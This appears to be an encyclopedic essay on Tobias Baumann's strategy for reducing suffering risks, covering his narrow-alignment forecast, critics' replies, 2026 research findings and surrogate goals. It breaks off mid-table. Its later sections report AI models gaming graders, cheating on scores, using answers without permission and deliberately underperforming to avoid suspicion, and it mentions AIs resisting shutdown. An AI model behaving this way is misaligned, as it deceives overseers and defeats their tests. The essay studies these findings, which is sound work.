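# Tobias Baumann's strategy for reducing s-risks beyond alignment failure

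## What s-risks are and why Baumann gives them priority

S-risks (suffering risks) are possible futures that contain suffering on an astronomical scale. Interest in them grew within effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Many effective altruists who care about the long-term future focus on human extinction or on artificial intelligence (AI) that escapes human control. Tobias Baumann belongs to a smaller group that puts preventing severe suffering first. He expects AI systems to do broadly what their operators intend, so he looks for the worst dangers in conflicts between powerful agents, the values of those in charge, and bad politics.

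In *AMA* (2020), a public question-and-answer session on the Effective Altruism Forum, Baumann said he encountered arguments for prioritising suffering "from the start", through German-speaking effective altruists at the Foundational Research Institute, now the Center on Long-Term Risk. In 2020 he founded the Center for Reducing Suffering with the writer Magnus Vinding, who notes in *About* that he left in 2026 to do independent research. According to the Center's *Team* page, Baumann had earlier worked as a quantitative trader at Jane Street Capital and done research at University College London. His thesis there, *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022), examined how an outside planner could use rewards and penalties to get learning programs to cooperate in games where they would otherwise learn to betray each other. His essays appear on his own website and the Center's.

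### Definition and types

*S-risk FAQ* (Baumann, 2017) gives two slightly different definitions of s-risk. One, from a 2016 essay by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, requires an event to cause suffering that is significant relative to all expected future suffering. The other requires suffering "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far".

Baumann does not count factory farming as an s-risk, even though people killed about 70 billion land animals for meat in 2020, according to figures cited in DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*. Baumann reserves the term for risks of suffering that would exceed present suffering by several orders of magnitude. He concedes that any such threshold is awkward, because s-risks themselves differ in severity by many orders of magnitude and a single cut-off hides this. He knew of attempts to fix the definition but of no clear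 solution.

*A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) classifies s-risks by how the suffering would come about. Incidental s-risks arise when someone pursuing another goal causes suffering as a side effect, and either doesn't care about it or won't make the sacrifices needed to avoid it. For example, an advanced AI system might simulate enormous numbers of people to learn about human psychology or to predict what a rival will do. If the simulated people can feel, this harms them on a vast scale. Factory farming is a smaller-scale example of the same pattern, since the cheapest way to produce meat makes animals miserable.

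Agential s-risks are those in which an agent causes suffering on purpose. To make the other side yield, one side in an escalating war might threaten the worst outcome it can devise, and might then carry out the threat. Sadism, hatred of an outgroup and the wish for revenge could also motivate an agent to cause suffering.

Natural s-risks can arise without a powerful agent. Wild animals on Earth suffer from hunger, disease and predation, and the same could be true on many other planets. If humans brought the animals there while making those planets habitable, Baumann would class the result as incidental instead. He worries least about natural s-risks because nobody has observed alien life and he sees little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering on that scale.

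Baumann calls these examples "informed guesses" and allows that together they might make up only a small fraction of s-risks. The rest may be as hard to foresee now as the atomic bomb was for a medieval scholar. A strategy aimed at one vividly imagined scenario may therefore miss most of the danger.

Many of the examples also assume that machines can suffer. Baumann supports this assumption with a familiar thought experiment, asking at what point feeling would stop if a brain's neurons were replaced one at a time with chips that do the same job. He does not consider the debate settled, but thinks a real possibility of artificial sentience is enough to justify concern. If machines cannot suffer, there would be far fewer potential victims, but they would still include wild animals on other planets and people under a dictator with advanced technology.

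### S-risks and extinction

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk, or x-risk, as one that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Extinction is the plainest case. Baumann's FAQ crosses this category with s-risks and gives an example for each combination:

| | S-risk | Not an s-risk |
|---|---|---|
| **X-risk** | Uncontrolled AI | Empty universe |
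| **Not an x-risk** | Suffering subroutines | Utopian future |

Suffering subroutines are parts of a computer system that can suffer while they do useful work. A rich and lasting civilisation could rely on them, and its potential would be intact by Bostrom's definition even though the suffering was immense. An empty universe is a total loss of potential but contains no suffering. The table depends on how one reads "potential". Someone who thinks that only a future free of severe suffering fulfils humanity's potential will count every s-risk as an x-risk too.

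In practice, preventing extinction and reducing s-risks sometimes conflict. Preventing extinction makes it more likely that there will be a future, including a very bad one. Knutsson's (2025) *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* considers extinction and astronomical suffering together, partly because a measure against one risk may increase another. Other measures, such as international cooperation, probably reduce both.

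### Three premises

In *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks*, Baumann (2020) bases the case for prioritizing s-risks on longtermism, a focus on suffering and a focus on worst-case outcomes. He treats each as a matter of degree.

Longtermism is the view that present actions matter most for their effects on the very long run. Baumann supports it on the grounds that a being's welfare counts the same whenever it lives and that future beings will probably vastly outnumber present ones. The main objection is that nobody knows how to influence such a distant future for the better. Later decisions can undo most of what people do now, and people get no feedback that would help them correct mistakes. Another objection is that a larger future population dilutes each person's influence. If a future is a thousand times as populous, a thousand times as much is at stake, but a thousand times as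 many people also shape the outcome, so each person's share of influence falls by the same factor. Baumann accepts that, at first sight, the higher stakes and the smaller influence might cancel exactly.

He answers that the present generation has a special position because it can affect later generations but they cannot affect it. This shows that early generations have influence, but not that they know how to use it well. DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, addresses this uncertainty more directly, arguing that the world may soon enter a state that it will not leave for a very long time, such as one in which an AI system has made its goals permanent. To do good, people would then need to foresee only which state the world enters, not everything that follows. DiGiovanni admits that it may be very hard to tell which states are more prone to s-risks. Baumann himself sets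 a modest target, the condition of civilisation one or two centuries from now.

The suffering focus has a moral part and a factual part. Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that give special weight to preventing suffering, especially severe suffering. The best-known of these, negative utilitarianism, makes reducing suffering the only goal. Milder views accept that happiness can outweigh suffering, but only when there is much more happiness than suffering. Some hold only the Asymmetry, which says that creating a miserable life is bad but creating a happy one is not comparably good. The opposing view is that great happiness can compensate for suffering and is as urgent as relieving it.

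The factual part concerns how much severe suffering there will be and how easily people can prevent it. Optimists argue that better technology will let people get what they want without causing harm, and that very few people want harm for its own sake. Baumann grants the argument some force, but answers that factory farming grew rapidly while the world was improving by many other measures, and that its victims had no voice. Artificial minds could be in the same position. Harmless alternatives also don't help when an agent inflicts suffering deliberately.

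To support focusing on worst cases, Baumann adapts a model with three possible futures. In the first, technology and better morals have abolished severe suffering; in the second, suffering continues at roughly its present level; in the third, an s-risk has come about. The premise is that an s-risk would add so much more suffering than abolishing present suffering would remove that preventing the s-risk matters most, even though it is less probable. As an illustration, if present suffering counts as 1 unit and the s-risk as 1 million, abolishing present suffering prevents 1 unit, while lowering the probability of the s-risk by one chance in 100,000 prevents about 10 units in expectation.

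The same arithmetic makes critics uneasy, because a large enough imagined catastrophe can outweigh anything, however improbable. Baumann speaks of a "fine line" between taking expected values seriously and falling for Pascalian reasoning. His mathematical note *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?* (2021) sets out several possible tests of whether extreme outcomes dominate. One is whether the worst 1% of futures contain more than half of expected suffering, or the worst 5% more than 80%. Another is whether the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, reaches about 0.75 when applied to suffering across possible futures.

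Baumann finds it plausible that future suffering is the product of many independent factors, such as the degree of conflict and the distribution of values. Such a product follows a lognormal distribution, whose Gini coefficient is erf(σ/2), where erf is the error function and σ measures the spread. Baumann leaves the size of σ open, but the coefficient is 0.52 at σ = 1 and 0.84 at σ = 2. At σ = 2 the distribution easily passes the Gini test but fails the other two, because the standard formula for lognormal shares gives only about 37% of expected suffering in the worst 1% of futures and 64% in the worst 5%.

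Precedents did not settle the question for him either. Deaths in war are heavily concentrated in the largest wars, which favours attention to extremes. The evidence from present-day suffering is less clear, since fishing and insect farming may rival factory farming. He also thought it "very unlikely" that large-scale threats would ever materialise, though they are one of the best-developed scenarios for extreme suffering. He ends the note by recommending a balance, with a significant fraction of resources for worst cases and the rest for other outcomes. At the 2020 session, he said more bluntly that the analysis "did not yield a clear conclusion" and that he considered the question open.

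The third premise, which singles out s-risks from future suffering in general, depends on a quantity that nobody has estimated. For the case as a whole, Baumann endorses "moderate versions of those premises but not strong ones". He thinks further work on s-risks is valuable, though not orders of magnitude more valuable than other work.

### Moral and factual disagreement

People who share Baumann's concern for the long-term future can still reject his priority, either because they value happiness more than he does or because they expect less suffering. When asked at the session which reason matters more, Baumann said that both play a significant role but guessed that the moral difference is larger. Jonas Vollmer, another effective altruist, agreed. He said most suffering-focused people he knew accepted that AI-assisted space colonisation has a small chance of producing futures full of happiness,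 and that on many moral views this chance dominates the expected value of the future.

Baumann's decision to prioritize s-risks depends in large part on his moral views. He says that someone with his factual beliefs but the values of William MacAskill, a leading longtermist philosopher, would probably not consider s-risks a top priority, though they would still have some reason for concern. He writes in his essay that people with other moral views could also prioritize s-risks if they were pessimistic enough about the future, but he says he is not that pessimistic.

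Althaus (2018), in *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*, introduced two ratios that make the distinction more exact. The N-ratio is the weight a person gives to suffering relative to happiness, and the E-ratio is the amount of happiness the person expects in the future for each unit of suffering. If H is expected happiness, S is expected suffering and N is the N-ratio, the future's net value is H − N × S, which is positive exactly when the E-ratio, H/S, is greater than N.

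Take an invented case with ten units of happiness expected for every unit of suffering. At a weight of 1 the future is worth 10 − 1 = 9, clearly positive. At a weight of 20 it is worth 10 − 20 = −10. Two people can thus agree on every fact and disagree about whether the future is good on balance. The more a person's E-ratio exceeds their N-ratio, the stronger the case for preventing extinction; the more the N-ratio exceeds the E-ratio, the stronger the case for reducing s-risks. (Baumann's FAQ turns the expected ratio upside down, so that a high figure there means pessimism.)

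N-ratios are only rough measures of how people weigh suffering against happiness. Althaus doubts that either has objective units, and proposes to compare people by their answers to thought experiments, such as how many people would have to live in a utopia before they would create it if 100 others had to suffer extremely. A person may not have a single N-ratio. Althaus imagines Anna, who would demand many years of flourishing in return for a minute of torture but would accept a week of depression for a single good hour. N-ratios also leave out tractability, so a person with a high N-ratio still has to ask whether anyone can do anything about s-risks.

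Some suffering-focused views hold that no finite amount of happiness can compensate for certain kinds of suffering. In an online poll, Baumann had answered that no length of bliss would compensate him for a day of drowning in lava. He said at the session that he would probably have answered differently if the poll had asked about one minute. He added that prioritising s-risks does not require such a view, since a finite but fairly high weight on suffering can be enough.

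Vollmer challenged the stricter views because some of them imply that most happy people alive today would be better off dead if they faced even a small chance of severe suffering later. He found this highly implausible. Others in the discussion replied that a death also causes grief and prevents any good the person might have done. Vollmer answered that these considerations hardly apply to a happy, well-read hermit alone on an island.

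Baumann conceded that some suffering-focused views imply that a contented person's life is not worth the risk, and that their advocates had often promoted those versions. He denied that all suffering-focused views imply this. One can value happiness and still accept the Asymmetry, or give priority to the worst off only when weighing one person against another, or care about what people themselves prefer. None of these views has that implication. The reply barely weakens his case, because s-risks mostly concern beings who do not exist yet, and the Asymmetry is about such beings. Baumann holds that the Asymmetry, combined with longtermism, could be enough to support a focus on s-risks. Critics of the Asymmetry deny that creating happy lives counts for so little.

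Baumann had written much on s-risks, but he had meanwhile begun to doubt how people framed the choice. He told the session that "x-risk vs s-risk" was "perhaps a false dichotomy", because there are far more ways to improve the long-term future than the two labels suggest. He preferred to look for measures that are good across many scenarios and moral views. His essay of the same year names two such measures, improving the political system and reducing malevolence.

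## The case that AI will do what its operators intend, 2017 to 2018

Someone who prioritizes s-risks must decide whether to work on AI and on which part of the problem. In *Strategic implications of AI scenarios*, Baumann (2017) compared technical research on AI systems with non-technical work such as policy, international cooperation and spreading altruistic values. The best-known technical task was the control problem, which is how to make an AI act in accordance with human values when it is far more capable than humans. Baumann argued that the case for technical work depends on whether this problem is central, how much work others will do on it anyway, and how well anyone can foresee what advanced AI will look like.

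Work on the control problem looks most valuable to someone who thinks uncontrolled AI is the default outcome. The case for it is also stronger if AI might pass very quickly from human level to far beyond it (a "hard takeoff"), or if advanced AI might arrive soon, while few people are working on safety. Spreading good values would be futile in a world of uncontrolled AI, because human values would no longer shape the future.

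If AI develops like an economy, with capabilities spread over many systems, there is no single agent to control. Baumann thought a more agent-like superintelligence would probably follow at some point. But by then far more capable minds would be driving events, so people today can hope to directly shape only the first kind of advanced AI. A slow transition would also give companies and governments time to react. Failures would become expensive, customers and regulators would demand safety, and effective altruists would have little money compared with industry. Baumann made an exception for questions that others would continue to neglect, which he expected to include s-risks.

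Baumann leaned towards expecting a slow takeoff, long timelines and economy-like AI, which made him "mildly sceptical" of technical work on the control problem. He added that he could not be very confident when many experts disagreed.

Two years later he expanded on this outlook in *Summary of my views on AI risk* (Baumann, 2019). He expected civilisation's collective capabilities to grow gradually, with AI overtaking humans in one domain after another. He thought advanced AI might take the form of many specialised services, as the engineer Eric Drexler proposed, or of software copies of human brains or people merging with machines. He thought it unlikely that any single actor would seize all power, and worried more about escalating conflicts between groups of humans equipped with AI. He called the probability of advanced AI within the next 10 or 20 years "very small".

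Part of his evidence came from share prices. In *What does the stock market tell us about AI timelines?* (Baumann, 2018), he reasoned that a 10% chance of superintelligence within ten years would multiply the value of leading AI companies. But when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, shares in DeepMind's parent company rose about 4%, while the Nasdaq rose 2%. He concluded that investors confidently rejected short timelines. Readers objected that most investors never consider unprecedented events, and that shares might be worth nothing after a very fast takeoff.

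### Gloor's case for putting AI first

Lukas Gloor, who co-wrote one of the definitions of s-risk that Baumann uses, argued for the opposite priority in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He says that greater intelligence makes a system better at pursuing its goals but does not change them, so it will probably be indifferent to human welfare unless designers deliberately give it human values. Gloor imagines a superintelligent spam filter that understands every moral objection to killing people but still decides that the safest way to reduce spam is to kill all possible spammers.

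Almost any goal also gives an AI reasons to acquire resources, prevent its own shutdown and keep its goals unchanged, so a mistake made at the start could become permanent. An AI that can improve its own design might go from below human level to vastly above it in less than a year, though Gloor calls this speculative and considers a slower takeoff plausible too. He cites a survey of the hundred most-cited AI researchers, in which the median estimates were 2024 for a 10% chance of human-level AI and 2050 for a 50% chance.

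Gloor therefore calls AI "the ultimate lever". A superintelligence might keep its goals for millions of years, whereas the effects of most other good work fade as societies change. The danger for people concerned with suffering is that such an AI might colonise space using workers that can feel, or simulate the evolution of life many times, without caring about the beings involved.

Magnus Vinding answered Gloor almost paragraph by paragraph in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*. His main complaint is that Gloor uses "intelligence" to mean both cognitive skill and the ability to achieve goals in general. The second also depends on power plants, machines and the accumulated technology of a whole society, which a program can't acquire just by thinking better. To show how far apart they were, Vinding broke the argument into eight steps, each conditional on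 the ones before, and guessed at the probabilities. Gloor's multiplied to about 0.77 and his own to about 0.00000004.

Vinding picked the numbers only as an illustration, and a product of eight small factors will always be tiny. A misaligned AI could also cause enormous suffering without all eight steps occurring. His other objection is that humans with advanced tools could colonise space too, and that every source of suffering on Gloor's list could arise under their control. This objection does not depend on the arithmetic, and it must be right for Baumann's strategy to work, since the strategy concerns futures in which people keep control.

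### Narrow alignment and the replies

In *Why I expect successful (narrow) alignment*, Baumann (2018) explained why he expected people to keep control of their AI systems. He defines narrow alignment as AI systems acting "broadly in line with what their human operators intend". The definition allows for bugs, as long as they are rarely catastrophic. It also allows for operators with bad intentions, and for a world in which every AI obeys its owner but competition leads to an outcome nobody wanted.

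In the discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Baumann said that, counting drifting values, failures of cooperation and economic pressures that override human values, he would put the chance of something going badly at well over 10%, "plausibly more than 50%". Wei Dai, a long-standing writer on AI risk, wanted the word "narrow" in the title so that readers would not mistake Baumann for a general optimist, and Baumann added it.

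Dai also wrote the most detailed reply, on 2 January 2019. He took issue with all three of the reasons that Baumann gave.

**Gradual and distributed progress.** Baumann's first reason is that the alignment problem may never arise in its usual form, where designers must get a single superintelligent agent right on the first attempt. If capabilities grow slowly across many systems, engineers can test, fix and redesign as they do with other technology. He thought the problem might hardly come up with brain emulations or brain-computer interfaces.

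Dai answered that even people who expect a soft takeoff mostly don't expect one slow enough for this, and that if AI did come that slowly, the other AI problems Baumann wanted to work on would become easier too. Baumann did not respond to this second point, though it weakens the case for moving effort from alignment to those problems. Dai also denied that distribution makes AI safer, arguing that an economy of AIs might be harder to steer than one agent. He suspected that people think of "distributed" as safe because they associate it with "gradual", and asked whether a fast, distributed rise of AI would be safer than a fast, centralised one.

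Baumann replied that one faulty system among many would not be able to take over the world, so people would have time to react. But he agreed that aligning a whole economy of AIs could be very hard and that distributed AI was not clearly safer overall. Distributed AI seemed worse from his suffering-focused perspective, because conflict is more likely among many powerful agents than when a single agent dominates.

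Few people worked on alignment in 2018, but Baumann expected huge investment once the problem became apparent, because an AI that doesn't reliably do what its owner wants has little economic use. He thought there would probably be warning signs, and noted that researchers could already see some misalignment in existing systems. He also expected later researchers to have better tools, perhaps including help from somewhat less powerful AI.

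Baumann gave several reasons to think the money would produce a solution to alignment. Designers can choose an artificial agent's structure and goals, which no employer can do with an employee. Only one of many possible approaches has to work. Nobody is trying to prevent a solution, which makes alignment "just an engineering challenge". He was less confident that society would solve the malicious use of AI, where an opponent does push back. He considered climate change mainly a problem of coordination, so he did not treat people's failure to stop that well-known danger as a counterexample.

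Dai pointed out that this assumes many people can do alignment research in parallel. If each step has to wait for the one before, a large increase in funding later can't make up for a late start. Baumann thought the work was fairly parallelisable and that later researchers would have the large advantage of knowing what the technology looked like. He asked for an example of a past technology whose safety had depended on starting very early, and nobody in the thread offered one.

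Dai's objection about incentives is harder to answer. He argued that the profit motive favors an AI that is useful now, even if it is not aligned in the long run. An owner could use rewards and punishments to control an AI that shares none of their values, and it would help only as long as those incentives lasted. Baumann split this into two cases. An owner who wants only short-term gain gets what they want, so any harm to others is a failure of cooperation, not of narrow alignment. An owner who cares about the long term has bought the wrong product, and with enough information would buy a better one. He admitted that assuming owners have this information is a strong assumption, since it may be hard to tell an AI that is aligned in the long run from one that is only useful now.

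**Learning what people want.** Baumann thought existing ideas had a fair chance of working even without more investment. He argued that although nobody can write down human values in code, a learning system powerful enough to be dangerous should also be powerful enough to learn what people approve of. Purely as an illustration, he imagined a neural network that reads a description of an outcome and predicts how much the human overseer would approve, and a second system that tries to bring about outcomes with high predicted approval.

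The obvious danger is that the network learns a slightly wrong version of human values and the second system pursues it forever. Baumann argued that the AI can learn that people dislike manipulation and dislike having a flawed plan locked in without having a perfect account of human values, and that it can keep checking with its overseer. Researchers call an AI that accepts correction corrigible. Baumann shared the intuition that there is a broad "basin of corrigibility", meaning that an AI that starts out roughly willing to be corrected will help people correct its remaining faults and so tend to become more corrigible.

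Dai doubted that AI could learn the difference between helping and manipulating, because people can't reliably tell them apart. Human judgement developed through dealing with other humans and may fail when the helper is a machine with abilities no human has. Baumann replied that he still felt that helping has a fairly simple core but was "not sure how to best articulate this intuition".

The machine-learning researcher Adam Gleave agreed that the field would probably solve the problem and gave particular weight to the argument from resources, but he rejected this argument. He wrote that a system that maximises predicted approval will search for outcomes that the predictor wrongly scores highly. Better learning algorithms would improve both the predictor and the system searching for its mistakes. In the experiments he knew of, a policy trained against a learned measure of reward often did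 worse than random on the true reward.

### From the forecast to a strategy

Baumann's own reasoning led him to put the probability of narrow alignment at about 90%. He lowered it to about 80% because other thoughtful people were less confident, though he acknowledged that it was unclear whose opinions should count. Dai compared this estimate with two others. Robert Wiblin, who had interviewed several experts, estimated a 1 to 10% risk of a serious catastrophe from AI within a century. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thought that alignment failures might destroy about 20% of the future's value if AI became solidly superhuman within 20 years. The three estimates measure different things, so they don't show who was most optimistic.

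Baumann accepts that a 10 or 20% chance of losing control of the future would be a strong reason to work on alignment, but only for people who think human control is what matters most about the future. He doesn't think human control matters most for s-risks, because obedient AI could still serve cruel or indifferent people, or be a weapon in their conflicts. He therefore ends *Why I expect successful (narrow) alignment* by advising people who want to reduce suffering to assume alignment will succeed and work on the s-risks that remain. He mentions moral advocacy, policy, and safety measures such as surrogate goals, which would redirect threats to a harmless target.

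A high probability is not enough to justify this advice, and Baumann says so in a footnote. It also requires that the tractability of influencing aligned and misaligned AI "does not differ to an extreme extent". A simple calculation shows how extreme the difference would have to be. Let p be the probability of alignment, A the suffering that a given effort prevents if AI turns out aligned, and M the suffering that the same effort, directed at the misaligned case, prevents if it turns out misaligned. Preparing for aligned AI does more good in expectation when

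p × A > (1 − p) × M, or equivalently M/A < p/(1 − p).

If the aligned case has a probability of 80%, the right-hand side is 0.8/0.2 = 4, so work on that case is the better choice unless effort in the misaligned case would prevent more than four times as much suffering. At 90% the threshold is nine, and at 50% it is one. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) applies the same method to AI timelines, weighing each scenario's probability against the impact effort would have in it.

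Baumann supports his premise by saying that he can't tell which case is more tractable. That is reasonable if the uncertainty is symmetrical. Suppose it is equally likely that A is 1 and M is 10, or that A is 10 and M is 1. Both then have an expected value of 5.5, so the higher probability of alignment favors working on the aligned case. But M/A also depends on how much suffering each case would involve. If misaligned AI would on average cause five times as much suffering as aligned AI, and effort could prevent the same share of it in either case, the misaligned case would deserve priority even if alignment were 80% likely. Baumann says only that it isn't obvious which would lead to more suffering. An 80% probability favors the aligned case by a factor of four, which is small when s-risks themselves differ by many orders of magnitude, so the argument is weaker than the 80% makes it sound.

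### The forecasts in 2026

Baumann was right that warning signs would appear and that much more effort would follow. Public tests now exist for many kinds of misbehaviour, and OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes inviting outside experts to assess its most advanced models. Help from less powerful AI, which he listed among the more speculative possibilities, has also arrived. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of AI agents work on ten measurable faults, including deception, flattery and giving in to harmful requests. The agents read the literature, proposed ways of retraining small models, ran the training and built on each other's results.

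For all ten faults, the agents' best method also improved the model's behaviour on a test the agents had never seen. The team also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because they could try about 150 methods while the humans could not revise theirs. More workers seem to speed things up, at least for measurable faults, which bears on Dai's question about parallel work. An agent cost about $4 an hour, against $150 for a human researcher, and in a single trial the agents did worse when they couldn't read one another's findings.

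In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Within about 60 hours, it raised that version's score on an automated audit of the ten faults to 65%, close to the released model's 72%. Sonnet 5 was optimising for this audit, so the score is weak evidence about faults the audit doesn't cover. Chen and colleagues warn that dangerous faults may have no test yet, or may show up only in tasks that last for days, in which case alignment could improve more slowly than capability. Their agents also cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance.

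Other evidence from 2026 goes against the idea that success will come easily. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked whether models do what developers want or what they believe is rewarded by the grader, the automated process that scores them in training. The two normally coincide, so the researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents in which what developers wanted differed from what the grader rewarded. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest and breaking it to finish a task.

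The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the model became more sensitive to the grader during training. The experiment shows what capability training can produce by itself, not how the finished product behaves. But Højmark and colleagues also collect signs of similar behaviour in newer models. One of Anthropic's Claude Mythos models gained access to the correct answers without permission, then handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious.

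This is close to the AI that Dai described, one that helps because helping is rewarded. It undermines Baumann's claim that nothing pushes against a solution. A model that acts to get high scores from its grader will try to do well on alignment tests too, and Højmark and colleagues found models that recognised a test for reward-seeking and chose the answer they predicted the testers wanted. The warning signs Baumann relied on could therefore become rarer while the problem remains. This doesn't refute a forecast about more advanced systems, and the growth in research supports that forecast, but it does make 90% look too confident. At 50%, the probability of alignment would no longer support his strategy.

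His timeline forecast has done worse. In October 2018 he put the probability of artificial general intelligence (AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can) at no more than 1 to 2% within ten years, and called it "very small" within 20. He argued that ground-breaking results were too rare, and that AI would not greatly speed up progress before it was highly intelligent. Two years of that decade remain, but AI agents now carry out whole research projects on the training of other AI, and both estimates were much too low.

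Baumann was more accurate about the form that progress would take. AI has advanced in one domain after another, and several competing companies build the leading models. But he wrongly expected gradual, distributed progress to be slow. One reader of his 2017 essay had suggested that programming skill would drive a fast takeoff, because an AI that writes software well can improve AI. Others replied that programming well across many fields might itself require general intelligence. No single system has made a sudden leap that would settle that argument, but AI's rise has been both fast and distributed, the possibility Dai asked about.

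By the reasoning of Baumann's 2017 essay, short timelines favour technical work on control, while heavy investment by others favours working on something else. Both conditions now hold, but he does not appear to have published revised estimates. The newest entry under AI on his website, from May 2020, is a summary of Drexler's work.

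## Technical measures against the worst outcomes from AI, from 2018

Baumann expected companies to pay for AI that does what its owner wants, so someone who wants to prevent s-risks could look for safety work that nobody has a commercial reason to do. In *An introduction to worst-case AI safety* (2018), he described such a field, worst-case AI safety, which is technical work on designing powerful AI so that it reliably avoids s-risks. The AI should not create large amounts of suffering as a means to its goals. Other agents should have no reason to extort it by threatening to cause suffering. The AI should also make no illegitimate threats of its own, or at least never carry them out.

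Worst-case safety overlaps with fail-safe AI, which is meant to ensure that if alignment fails, the result at least doesn't involve vast suffering. Protecting a perfectly obedient AI against extortion belongs to worst-case safety but is not a fail-safe measure, because alignment hasn't failed. Fail-safe measures could also help conventional safety, but Baumann doubts they could replace alignment. If designers bar an AI from one harmful plan, it may pick the most similar plan that nobody thought to bar.

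Baumann's case for the field's importance, like the case for prioritizing s-risks, depends partly on how much weight one gives to suffering. He claims only a modest advantage in tractability. Preventing a few specific outcomes is less ambitious than giving an AI the whole of human values, but the hard part may be getting any reliable guarantee about a powerful AI, in which case the smaller aim helps little.

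Baumann's argument depended more on neglectedness. He counted future as well as present effort, and expected market forces to bring many people into alignment work. He saw no comparable economic incentive for precautions against s-risks and doubted they would ever become mainstream, so he thought a few altruists could make a large difference.

The argument is stronger for some precautions than others. Parts of a computer system might be able to suffer, but they are not customers, so a company may gain nothing by protecting them. But a company whose AI controls valuable assets has its own reason to protect the AI against extortion, the problem that Baumann's best-developed technical proposal addresses.

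### How surrogate goals work

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that draws threats away from what an agent originally cared about. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Baumann coined the name in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017), a runner-up for the AI alignment prize.

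In his example, Alice wants money but cares even more about staying alive, so Bob can threaten to kill her unless she pays. Before he does, Alice changes her goals so that she also cares strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob learns of this and threatens to make the sphere instead. Alice takes this as seriously as a death threat and is as likely to pay as before. If she refuses and Bob carries out his threat, he makes the sphere and Alice stays alive.

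To use invented numbers, suppose Alice pays 70% of the time, loses 1 unit when she pays and 1,000 if she is killed, and Bob always carries out his threat when she refuses. By her original goals, her expected loss from a death threat is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1,000 = 300.7. With the sphere, it is 0.7. Bob gets paid as often either way, so he has no reason to resist the change. Alice still loses money to extortion, and Bob may still grow more powerful from it.

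Baumann thought people could hardly alter their own goals like this, but designers could build a surrogate goal into an AI. Without one, an AI that has learned what humans value might attract threats to kill people, since killing people would be an effective way to violate its goals.

The surrogate goal must not distract the agent when nobody is threatening it, so Baumann chose something as rare as a sphere of one exact size. Alternatively, the goal could lie dormant until someone makes a threat, but then the AI would have the difficult task of telling threats from ordinary trade. The surrogate must also be unrelated to the original goal. If Alice chose "prevent murder", a death threat would threaten both goals. Even with the sphere, Bob might threaten both goals to raise the stakes, so Baumann suggests that Alice should mind larger spheres more, which would let Bob raise the stakes with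 a bigger sphere instead.

Bob also has to believe that Alice's goals have changed. If he suspects a trick, he will threaten her life as before. Once her goals have changed, she has a reason to hide the change, because anyone who knows about the sphere can use it against her. Baumann hoped that advanced AI systems could verify each other's goals, perhaps by running faithful simulations.

Finally, threats against Alice should become neither more nor less attractive, a property Baumann calls threatener-neutrality. If making the sphere is easier than committing a murder, she invites more extortion. If it is harder, Bob is worse off and may punish her for the change by targeting her original goals.

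Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk who had considered a similar idea, objected that such an agent would be unstable because Alice, who now cares about the sphere, would have reason to protect that goal with another surrogate or to delete it. Baumann answered that she could also value keeping her new goals, though he admitted it wasn't clear how to implement this. He thought the problem would not arise for an agent that chooses the best overall policy in advance, since it could take threats about spheres seriously without changing its goals.

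His follow-up, *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* (2018), focuses on what the two sides don't know about each other. Suppose Bob would lose 10 by making the sphere and either 8 or 12 by killing Alice, and only he knows which. If he would lose 8, he threatens her life and the surrogate goal fails. Alice can reduce his loss from making the sphere so that he prefers that threat in both cases, but this also makes extortion more attractive. With perfect information, a tiny concession would be enough. In *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019), he began to model this mathematically, treating what the threatener would lose, such as reputation, as private knowledge.

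Another difficulty is that people infer goals from behaviour. Alice avoids danger every day, which is good evidence that she wants to live, but if she never spends anything on preventing spheres, Bob has little reason to believe that she minds them. Spending resources to convince him defeats part of the purpose. Threateners also rely on what they know about whole populations, so in a fistfight nobody will believe that a particular opponent hates a tap on the chest more than a punch in the face. A punch can also affect the rest of the fight by knocking someone out, which a tap can't do.

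### Safe Pareto improvements

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) developed the idea into a more general theory in *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. A safe Pareto improvement does this no matter how the parties would otherwise have behaved, so they don't need to agree on who would have won. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's model, people send representatives to play a game for them and jointly change the representatives' instructions.

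That requires each side to see how the other's representative makes decisions. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, instead use promises that others can check afterwards. In their example, two countries dispute a seaway that melting ice has opened. Each can announce a claim to the disputed part or send its navy. Each hopes to win, so they can't agree on a settlement. They can, however, first play the dispute on paper. Each secretly writes "announce" or "navy", and both have promised to act on a prearranged lottery for every pair of answers. The lotteries turn a payoff of v into one of 0.6v + 2:

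| Choices | Original payoffs | Payoffs after the paper game |
|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
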